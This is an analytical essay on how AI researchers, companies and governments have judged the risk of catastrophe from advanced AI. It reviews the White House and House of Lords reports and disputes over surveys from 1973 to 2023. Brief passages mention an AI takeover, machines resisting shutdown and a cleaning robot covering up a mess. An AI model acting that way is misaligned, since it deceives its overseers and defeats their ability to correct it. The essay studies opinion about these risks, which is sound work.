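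A person's discipline may have mattered more than their employer. Computer scientists filled the AAAI panel, while a philosopher led the Oxford institute and a philosopher and an astronomer helped to found the Cambridge one. But Russell is an exception, as is Pinker, a psychologist who dismissed the danger. Surveys that compare theorists with technical researchers, or industry with academia, are better evidence than these individual cases.

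There are too few famous names to show a pattern. Suppose six of ten well-known people from companies were worried, compared with four of ten from universities. Splitting the same twenty people into two groups of ten at random would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. A gap of about eight to two would be needed to take the difference seriously. Even that standard is too lenient, because it treats famous people as a random sample and assumes that each belongs to one group. In 2018 LeCun and Ng both held university posts alongside their company jobs, and Brooks had spent decades as a professor while starting robot companies.

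### What organisations told the White House

The White House invited comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of 14 that touched on safety or the long term.

The businesses disagreed with one another. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, which "fundamentally misunderstand[s]" the technology. Google cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by its own researchers and others on failures such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess rather than removing it. OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow asked for public money to study how machines could learn what their users want. Manuel Beltran of Boeing gave the gloomiest reply from industry, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He worried even more that the richest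 and most powerful people would make working copies of their own brains.

Some of the firmest dismissals came from organisations that did not sell AI. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

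In their replies on regulation, AAAI was more open to government limits than MIRI, which was far more worried about superintelligence. AAAI thought the fear rested on false perceptions, but it suggested that government consider limiting how fast and how widely automated systems make decisions in some settings, so that people could supervise them. MIRI recommended against broad regulation and asked for research. We can't tell from the 14 extracts what share of any group held each view, because MIRI chose them and has a position of its own. But they include enough exceptions to suggest that where people worked was a poor guide to their views.

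### Governments

The White House published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's technology committee wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", though prudence called for some attention. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. "Consensus" was too strong a word, because a footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries later.

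The committee's best argument was that it did not have to decide who was right, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. These included work on current security, privacy and safety problems, and investment in research on longer-term capabilities. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty if there are decades to spare. It is less convincing if preparation also takes decades, or if Musk was right that companies cannot slow down separately, since a government that believed him would have started on common rules.

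The government hoped for some warning that general AI was approaching, and officials asked researchers what signs to look for. Some suggested a robot that could do all of a household's cleaning. Others suggested a single method that worked in areas that had previously needed several, and still others suggested progress on carrying knowledge from one task to a new one. Language models later made great progress on the last two before any robot could clean a house as a person does, so an official watching only for the robot would have missed that progress.

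In an interview with *Wired* around the same time, parts of which the Future of Humanity Institute republished, President Obama said he had told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to worry instead about hostile groups breaking into computer systems. He also said that an algorithm whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles would be a problem if it taught itself and was very effective, which is close to Bostrom's argument. He joked that somebody should stay near the power cord, a reassurance Russell was already tired of hearing.

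Obama also thought it was prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence over the next "three decades, five decades", and trusted that later generations would see it coming and "figure it out". He focused on the economy. Jezebel's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* quotes him as saying that most people weren't spending much time worrying about the singularity.

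Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, thought the White House had played down AI. Its report mentioned that many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and wanted to avoid alarming the public, but his only stated reason was that they were very smart.

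Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, was more worried than the officials of 2016. He had nearly skipped a conference session on AI but stayed to hear about a Go program that taught itself, and the discussions he then organised increased his concern. In his 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he thought machines were more likely to misinterpret their instructions than to rebel. He asked whether slight deviations could "cascade into catastrophic departures", and wanted a presidential commission. He worried more that people would come to depend on decisions nobody could explain.

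Kissinger admitted that he lacked technical competence, and this shows in parts of his writing. He wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives", but later that a Go program has only one purpose, to win, and its designers had given it that purpose. Still, he was out of office and had no AI company to defend or safety institute to fund, so neither explanation based on self-interest easily accounts for his views.

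In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence spent nine months on the subject. Britain had DeepMind and the centres at Oxford and Cambridge, so politicians could easily hear from people who took the long-term risk seriously, and some of those people gave evidence. Beard's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), written with help from colleagues at CSER, opened with AI's benefits and who would receive them. In the committee's report, *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, members who had discussed superintelligent machines concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) objected, citing Hawking. In PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords contrasted Musk with Zuckerberg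 and said the committee had looked beyond both.

Both official bodies reached much the same conclusion, as did Obama. This may be partly because officials have to answer for present problems, and partly because they consulted the same experts. The White House cited Stanford's panel and relied on the supposed consensus in industry. However, two official reports are a small sample of the world's governments.

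### Who gains from doubt, and who from fear

In 2018 Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether companies might use scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He presented the work in *October Newsletter*. He distinguished scepticism that aims at understanding from "politicized" scepticism, which aims at some other result. His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unresolved.

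Baum thought the tactic could work even better for AI. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, and the people who know the technology best are the ones who would build it. He compared relying on them to having tobacco agronomists study whether tobacco causes cancer. Companies like Facebook and Google also have great influence over what the public reads.

But Baum did not find that it was already happening on any scale. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and most of those he discussed did not seem to be speaking for industry. A survey of 45 AGI projects had found only two that dismissed concern about the risk. He thought the most significant hints came from academics protecting their field. AI researchers had promised too much before, and after a damning report in 1973 Britain's research council cut their funding drastically. In a submission to the White House, Koenig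 warned that exaggerated beliefs about AI would lead to disappointment and "a backlash against AI research". This supports Baum's view, but an honest researcher who remembered the earlier cuts would have written the same thing.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, made the accusation much more strongly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He argued that AI researchers' careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development, and that any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest. He added that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. The second point is partly true, but together the two would disqualify almost everyone outside Yampolskiy's own field. Safety researchers' own careers and funding, and the funding of Baum's institute, depend on other people believing in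 the danger.

Critics had already made the opposite charge against Musk. In 2017 Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* that some saw his warnings as a way of "buffing his brand" and part of a sales strategy. The suspicion that warnings bring in money has some basis, since the Future of Life Institute's 2016 submission asked for more funding for safety research, including MIRI's agenda. There is less support in these years for the idea that the warnings were meant to win helpful regulation. MIRI advised against broad rules, and Bostrom saw no need for any yet. Musk did want rules, and a pause for everyone would have helped developers who were behind, but it would have applied to Tesla and OpenAI too.

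Baum also saw that a company might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory as a whole. If Zuckerberg's calm and Hassabis's concern both serve a company's interest, then that interest doesn't predict which of the two a company will express.

Self-interest also does a poor job of explaining individuals' views. Russell warned about AI even though restrictions would hurt the field in which he had spent his career. Etzioni ran a nonprofit institute and Pinker had no AI business, and neither was much worried. Someone could invent a motive for each of them, but that would not make their arguments wrong. The merit of Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy does not depend on who pays him. Self-interest matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as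 a company's description of how safe its unreleased systems are.

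## What surveys found from 1973 to 2019, and the dispute over them

At least four surveys between 1972 and 2019 asked AI researchers how much harm very capable machines might do. In the three that asked for probabilities, respondents doing technical work typically put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2 and 8 per cent, and the chance of a good outcome much higher. Surveys by Oren Etzioni and Toby Walsh asked only when such machines might arrive. Etzioni nevertheless presented his results as evidence about danger, which started a public dispute in the autumn of 2016.

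### A poll from 1972

Donald Michie, who directed Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence, published the earliest of these polls in *Nature*. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

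We can't turn these words into numbers. Michie did not report how many people skipped the question, what he meant by a takeover, or what probability "substantial" stood for. Two people who both put the risk at 5 per cent might have chosen different words, one because 5 per cent is small and the other because the stakes are large. But the poll shows that people in the field disagreed about the danger four decades before Bostrom's book.

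The same people estimated how long it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. Müller and Bostrom reprinted the results as 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents and puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022. Only about 18 people expected such a machine within twenty years. If nearly everyone also answered the takeover question, some of those who saw a serious risk must have thought the machines were fifty years away or more.

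AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish whether Michie had run the poll himself. The historian Rosamund Powell found from the archives that he had. According to her *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), he first used the questionnaire in June 1972 at a small conference on Lake Como about the social implications of machine intelligence. He gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. He then sent it to the 67.

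The participants at Lake Como listed dangers similar to those discussed in 2016. These included losing control of systems too complex to understand, giving "political megalomaniacs" new tools, and cut-throat international competition. Yet John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said it was "too early to speculate". Powell considers that claim disingenuous, because the group was speculating freely, and attributes it partly to worries about funding. Seth Baum had a similar suspicion about academic sceptics in 2018.

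Müller and Bostrom found only a few polls from the next four decades, and report mainly their findings about dates. The answers depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41 per cent of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Three years later, Baum and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. They thought a machine was as likely as not to pass the Turing test by 2040.

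### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

This is a problem for anyone who reads a single figure from Müller and Bostrom as the opinion of "experts". They sent their questionnaire to four very different groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- People who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Few of them did technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
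- People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other.
- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

They asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would someday exist and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives each group's average probability for each effect, in per cent.

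| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Fairly good | Neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| General intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

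The 18 per cent in the bottom right corner is the average probability that respondents gave to a catastrophe, not the share of respondents who expected one. Müller and Bostrom added it to the 13 per cent for "on balance bad" and reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome.

The overall figure also depends on how many people from each group happened to reply. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, or 42 per cent, and it was the most worried of the four. We can see how much this matters by recombining the groups. Weighting each group's average by its number of replies gives

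(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17 per cent,

which is close to the published 18. (Rounding or skipped questions could explain the difference.) Leaving out only the AGI group gives 12 per cent. Counting only the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gives

(26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 55 = 7 per cent.

Changing who counts as an expert is enough to lower the estimated risk from 18 to 7 per cent, even if nobody changes their mind.

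There is a case for surveying each group. People at an AGI conference had probably thought harder about general AI than someone who had spent a career on, for example, scheduling algorithms. But people choose to attend such conferences because they think general AI is achievable and important. The attendees' answers were consistent with this. They gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52 per cent, compared with 28 per cent among the most-cited authors, so they were both unusually hopeful and unusually worried. The philosophers and theorists were nearly as worried but much less hopeful.

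Müller and Bostrom contrast "theoretical" groups with "technical" ones. These labels are poor, because they write elsewhere in the paper that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The AGI group seems to differ from the Greek researchers more in its interest in general AI than in the kind of work it did.

Even the 7 per cent may overstate what a typical technical researcher thought, because it is a mean. If nine people answer 2 per cent and a tenth answers 62, the mean is 8 per cent. Müller and Bostrom gave medians for their questions about dates but only means for this question.

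Müller and Bostrom worried about who had declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics felt the same way, the results would exaggerate support for the idea that human-level AI is coming. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three then responded. They did not expect human-level AI notably later than the other respondents did, but three people are too few to rule out bias, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their predicted dates, not their views on catastrophe.

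### Etzioni's poll and the quarrel of autumn 2016

Bostrom used the survey in *Superintelligence*, but Etzioni suspected that leading AI researchers were more cautious about dates than its respondents. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it usually gives to people who have made significant contributions for a decade or more. The only question, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

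Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41 per cent. None chose "in the next 10 years", six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never. The respondents included Hinton, Brooks and Russell.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was such a threat. Etzioni combined the last two answers and found that 92.5 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was either more than 25 years away or impossible. He argued that nearly all respondents therefore considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

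He also printed some of the fellows' comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats several of them. One fellow thought superintelligence would take far longer than 25 years: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, pointing out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on a date. They also objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether AI was a threat, and had treated a late date as a denial of danger. By that reasoning, they wrote, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change and scold the people who raise them, because the worst effects are more than 25 years away. They suggested Etzioni could just as well have used the headline "75 percent of experts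 think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

The climate comparison shows that "far away" and "not a threat" are different claims. Etzioni could have replied that scientists can measure the warming that has already happened, whereas nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. That difference is a good reason to be less sure about the danger from AI, but his poll had no data on whether AI is a threat.

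Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two surveys conflicted. The Future of Humanity Institute, which was Bostrom's institute and where Dafoe was a research associate, said the pair had compared the results in more detail and found them similar. The published figures support them. The median most-cited author in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, then 37 years away, and superintelligence an even chance of following within another 30 years. Someone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Bostrom thought the experts' median dates were too early, so Etzioni was not contradicting him about timing.

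Dafoe and Russell's own evidence that experts were worried was weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are "on balance bad". On average, respondents gave the milder outcome a 13 per cent chance and the catastrophe 8 per cent, so most of the probability Dafoe and Russell were counting was for outcomes that were not existential.

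Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and Bostrom had accepted. He thought they all agreed that people should avoid personal attacks, that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He called the use of data the key point of his article. He did not answer the complaint that his data were about something else, and said only that they still differed on many details and that "time will tell".

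By 2019 the article had a softer headline, according to which most experts said AI "Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but the poll doesn't support that headline either.

Etzioni's poll is fairly good evidence for a narrower claim, that very few senior AI researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was close. It had 80 distinguished respondents and a response rate of 41 per cent, while Müller and Bostrom had 29 respondents from their group of most-cited authors. None of Etzioni's 80 expected superintelligence within a decade, though newspaper coverage in 2014 and 2015 could have led readers to think the field did.

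Only the 20 "never" answers bear directly on whether superintelligence is a threat, because they rule out its ever existing. The 54 people who chose "more than 25 years" could have held any view of the danger. They included Russell, who was worried, and the category had no upper limit, so it would also have included someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who had some sympathy with Etzioni's doubts about the earlier sample, thought the question too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to conclude much. Respondents could have read "when" as asking for the date at which superintelligence becomes likely or the date by which they would be nearly certain of it.

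Etzioni's own view was also milder than his headline. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He didn't think it was urgent, and he had evidence for that from his own institute, which had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. Thousands of teams competed, and none scored above 60 per cent on the multiple-choice questions.

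Etzioni and Russell agreed that superintelligence was probably more than 25 years away and that the danger was worth some thought. They disagreed about how much thought it deserved in 2016, a question that a poll of the fellows could have included.

### Asking about the danger itself

Dafoe had already run such a poll. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, he, Katja Grace and three colleagues surveyed people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. They wrote to 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. This was a more sensible way to find experts than Müller and Bostrom's, because these conferences choose papers for their research on machine learning, not for their authors' opinions about superintelligence. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so people could not decline because they disliked it.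 Those who answered had somewhat fewer citations than a sample of those who did not, and had spent about two and a half years less in the field.

The question about harm in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) closely followed Müller and Bostrom's wording. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

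The median answer for this outcome was 5 per cent, so half the respondents saw at least that much chance that the long-run result of their field's success would be about as bad as extinction. The other medians were 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for on balance good, 20 for more or less neutral and 10 for on balance bad. The five add up to 80 rather than 100 because each is the middle answer to a separate part of the question, and no single person need have given all five.

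AI Impacts thought a figure like that from people familiar with the work deserved special attention, but acknowledged that it might only show people misusing small probabilities. A respondent who has divided 95 per cent among four of the five answers has to give the remaining 5 to the last one. The survey's other questions about danger are useful here because they did not ask for a probability of disaster.

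Grace and her colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. According to the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 11 per cent said it was not a real problem and 19 per cent said it was real but unimportant. The remaining 70 per cent called it at least moderately important, though only 5 per cent placed it among the most important problems in the field.

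They then asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field. In response, 63 per cent said it was less valuable or much less valuable, 28 per cent said it was about as valuable, and around 8 per cent said it was more valuable. Few dismissed the problem as too easy, and most thought it was as hard as others in the field or harder.

These two answers would have been useful in the argument that autumn, because they counted against both sides. Etzioni's subtitle was wrong, since most researchers accepted that Russell had identified a problem of some importance. But most also agreed with Etzioni in practice, because they thought people had better things to work on for the time being. Russell had not persuaded them that the problem was urgent, which was the point he cared about most.

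AI Impacts drew a more favourable conclusion. It reported "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments, and noted that a third thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. The figure is correct, but nearly two thirds thought the problem less valuable, and Russell's conclusion was that people should start work on it. Support for the premises was uneven too. Half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. Respondents gave a median 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of HLMI.

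Researchers were more sympathetic to a broader goal, with 48 per cent wanting society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and only 12 per cent wanting less. This can be consistent with the low value they put on Russell's problem, because "the risks of AI" can include biased software and unreliable cars as well as machines that resist shutdown. Very few people worked on any kind of AI safety in 2016, so someone could want more of it and still rank it below most other research. The survey also gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the two groups of respondents only partly overlapped.

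Of the respondents who answered a question about what people misunderstand when they worry about future AI, 74 described a misunderstanding. The most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate of progress. Eleven said people wrongly expect AI to control us or come into conflict with us. Only two said people think strong AI is further away than it is. Evidently, researchers could find public fears exaggerated and still think a catastrophe was possible.

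The combined forecast was an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, though respondents who were first asked about human occupations gave much later dates. Individual answers varied enormously, which is easy to miss in a headline about what "experts think". Slate Star Codex pointed out that some respondents were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

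### Walsh's check on the dates

Toby Walsh surveyed 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists in January and February 2017, and reported the results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He mainly wanted to know which jobs machines would take. He asked about HLMI only at the end, using Müller and Bostrom's definition, and did not ask whether it would be dangerous.

Walsh shared Etzioni's suspicion that AGI enthusiasts had made Müller and Bostrom's dates earlier, and his survey results support it. The median AI researcher gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, and the median roboticist by 2065. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had said 2040, almost the same as the 2039 Walsh got from 548 readers of a news website, most of whom were probably not experts.

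The AGI group therefore affected Müller and Bostrom's results on both questions, but it affected the risk figure more than the dates. The most-cited authors in the survey gave a median date of 2050, ten years later than the AGI group. The AGI group's average estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was three times that of the most-cited authors.

### The 2019 survey

The last survey of the decade partly repeated the 2016 one, and Dafoe and Baobao Zhang worked on both. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They received 524 responses, or 20 per cent, mostly in September and October 2019, but had to send some people a corrected version the following March because of a technical error. They also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied.

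The question about long-run effects was answered by 373 people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, again with human extinction as the example, was 2 per cent, down from 5 per cent in 2016. The medians for extremely good and on balance bad outcomes stayed at 20 and 10 per cent respectively. The median rose from 25 to 27 per cent for on balance good and fell from 20 to 16 per cent for neutral.

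Zhang and colleagues described the two surveys as consistent and did not conclude that researchers' fear of extinction had more than halved during years when public warnings were common. They turned each person's answers into a single score, with 1 for "on balance good" and 0 for neutral, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.59. If opinion had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 times in 100.

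Their test is a sound measure of general optimism but a weak test of whether views on extinction had changed. On an evenly spaced scale, an extremely bad outcome scores −2, only twice as bad as one that is "on balance bad". Suppose every researcher had cut the probability of extinction from 5 per cent to 2 and moved those three percentage points to neutral. The average score would have risen by just 0.06, although everyone now thought extinction much less likely. The test cannot reliably detect a rise of 0.07, so it would probably have missed this change too.

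The drop may have more mundane explanations. People who estimate small probabilities tend to pick round numbers such as 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent, so a median can jump from 5 to 2 when a modest number of people change their answers. Most of the respondents were also different people. The newly contacted respondents were given an easier definition of human-level AI, under which machines need to do only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the definitions in how good or bad people expected the outcome to be.

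The newly contacted researchers gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2060, nearly the same date as the researchers surveyed in 2016 had given. Among 49 people whose answers Zhang and colleagues could match across both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for them to be confident that the change was real, but the answers give no sign that these researchers had come to expect human-level machines sooner over the three years.

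Zhang and colleagues called their respondents optimistic, and overall the answers were. But at least half of the respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 2% or more.

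## What surveys of AI researchers have found since 2022

In the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Katja Grace's Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts lists the results as forthcoming, and the latest published answers date from October 2023.

### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

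In the summer of 2022 Grace and her colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 (17 per cent) took part. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at those two conferences or in four other leading venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They had working addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. They paid respondents $50 because a pilot had shown that many more people responded when paid. In the invitation, they described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

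Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers came to expect human-level machines much sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, and the 2023 statement on extinction risk appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The new venues do not explain the change, since researchers who published there gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML.

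The average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome was 20 per cent in 2016 and 2019 but 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023, so researchers had become less optimistic before ChatGPT was released.

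### Four questions about extinction

Everyone in the 2023 round answered the same question about long-run effects as in 2016. They assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided a probability of 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person also answered one of three more direct questions, which all asked what probability they put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first question named "future AI advances" as the cause, and the second named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years".

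The table combines figures from the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* with figures from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Question | Replies | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Share answering 10% or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5 | 9 | 38 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47 |
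| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51 |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41 |

The median answer to the control question was 10 per cent, double that of the others, but the responses themselves differed much less. Few people choose anything between 5 and 10, so a small difference in responses can move the median from one to the other. On the control question 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 or more, just enough to make the median 10. On the first direct question 47 per cent did, and the median was 5.

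Respondents still gave higher estimates on the control question than on the question about AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine.

The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, so respondents who saw a danger seem to have mostly expected it within a century.

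### Why the mean is three times the median

A few very high answers can raise a mean without moving the median. Suppose twenty people gave these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90

The median answer is 5 and the mean is 16.25, almost exactly the same as for the first direct question. Nine of the twenty people (45 per cent) answered 10 or more, which is also close to the result for that question. The three highest answers add up to 210 of the total of 325, and without them the mean would be less than 7.

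These numbers are invented, but the published results do put a limit on the real ones. Half the respondents answered 5 per cent or less, so they can have contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2. Another 3 per cent of respondents answered between 5 and 10, which adds at most 0.3. The remaining 47 per cent must therefore have averaged at least

(16.2 − 2.8) ÷ 0.47 = 28 per cent.

As a group, the people who gave at least 10 per cent saw more than a one in four chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

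The median of 5 per cent is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but reporting only that figure leaves out a large and very worried minority. The mean of 16 per cent, which gives every researcher's estimate equal weight, overstates what most researchers believe if it is reported alone.

The long-run question had the same median but a lower mean, 9 per cent. Unlike the direct questions, it required five probabilities to add up to 100. This probably lowered the high answers, because anyone who wanted to put 60 per cent on disaster had only 40 per cent left for the other four outcomes.

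### What "at least 10 per cent" means

The most quoted result is that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures are the share of respondents, not the chance of disaster, and they vary because the question was worded in four ways. A respondent who answered exactly 10 per cent is included in that share but sees a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such an outcome.

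In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Similarly, 41 per cent of the 2,352 AI scientists in a separate survey by Luye Bao and colleagues saw both high risks and high benefits.

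Fifty-eight per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, and 42 per cent put it lower. Newspapers tended to turn these individual estimates into a collective claim, as in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. Grace told *New Scientist* that the general belief in a risk that was not tiny was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". That is a sensible reading, because the belief turned up in nearly every group. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56 per cent gave at least 5 per cent, as did 48 per cent of those who had worked in their area for 20 years or more.

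Researchers in universities and in companies had the same median, 5 per cent, when asked directly about extinction. This is much better evidence than the views of famous people in the 2010s, and it supports the same conclusion. Answers differed more by region, with a median of 10 per cent among people who had taken their first degree in Asia and 5 per cent among those who had taken theirs in Europe or North America.

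Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may have made people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also contains a much stronger version of this result, in which 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. That version is best ignored, because another table in the same appendix puts the median for what appears to be the same group at 5 per cent, and the two figures cannot both be right.

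Many respondents who had doubts about AI themselves also thought other people's concerns came from misunderstanding. Overall, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research.

### What researchers wanted done

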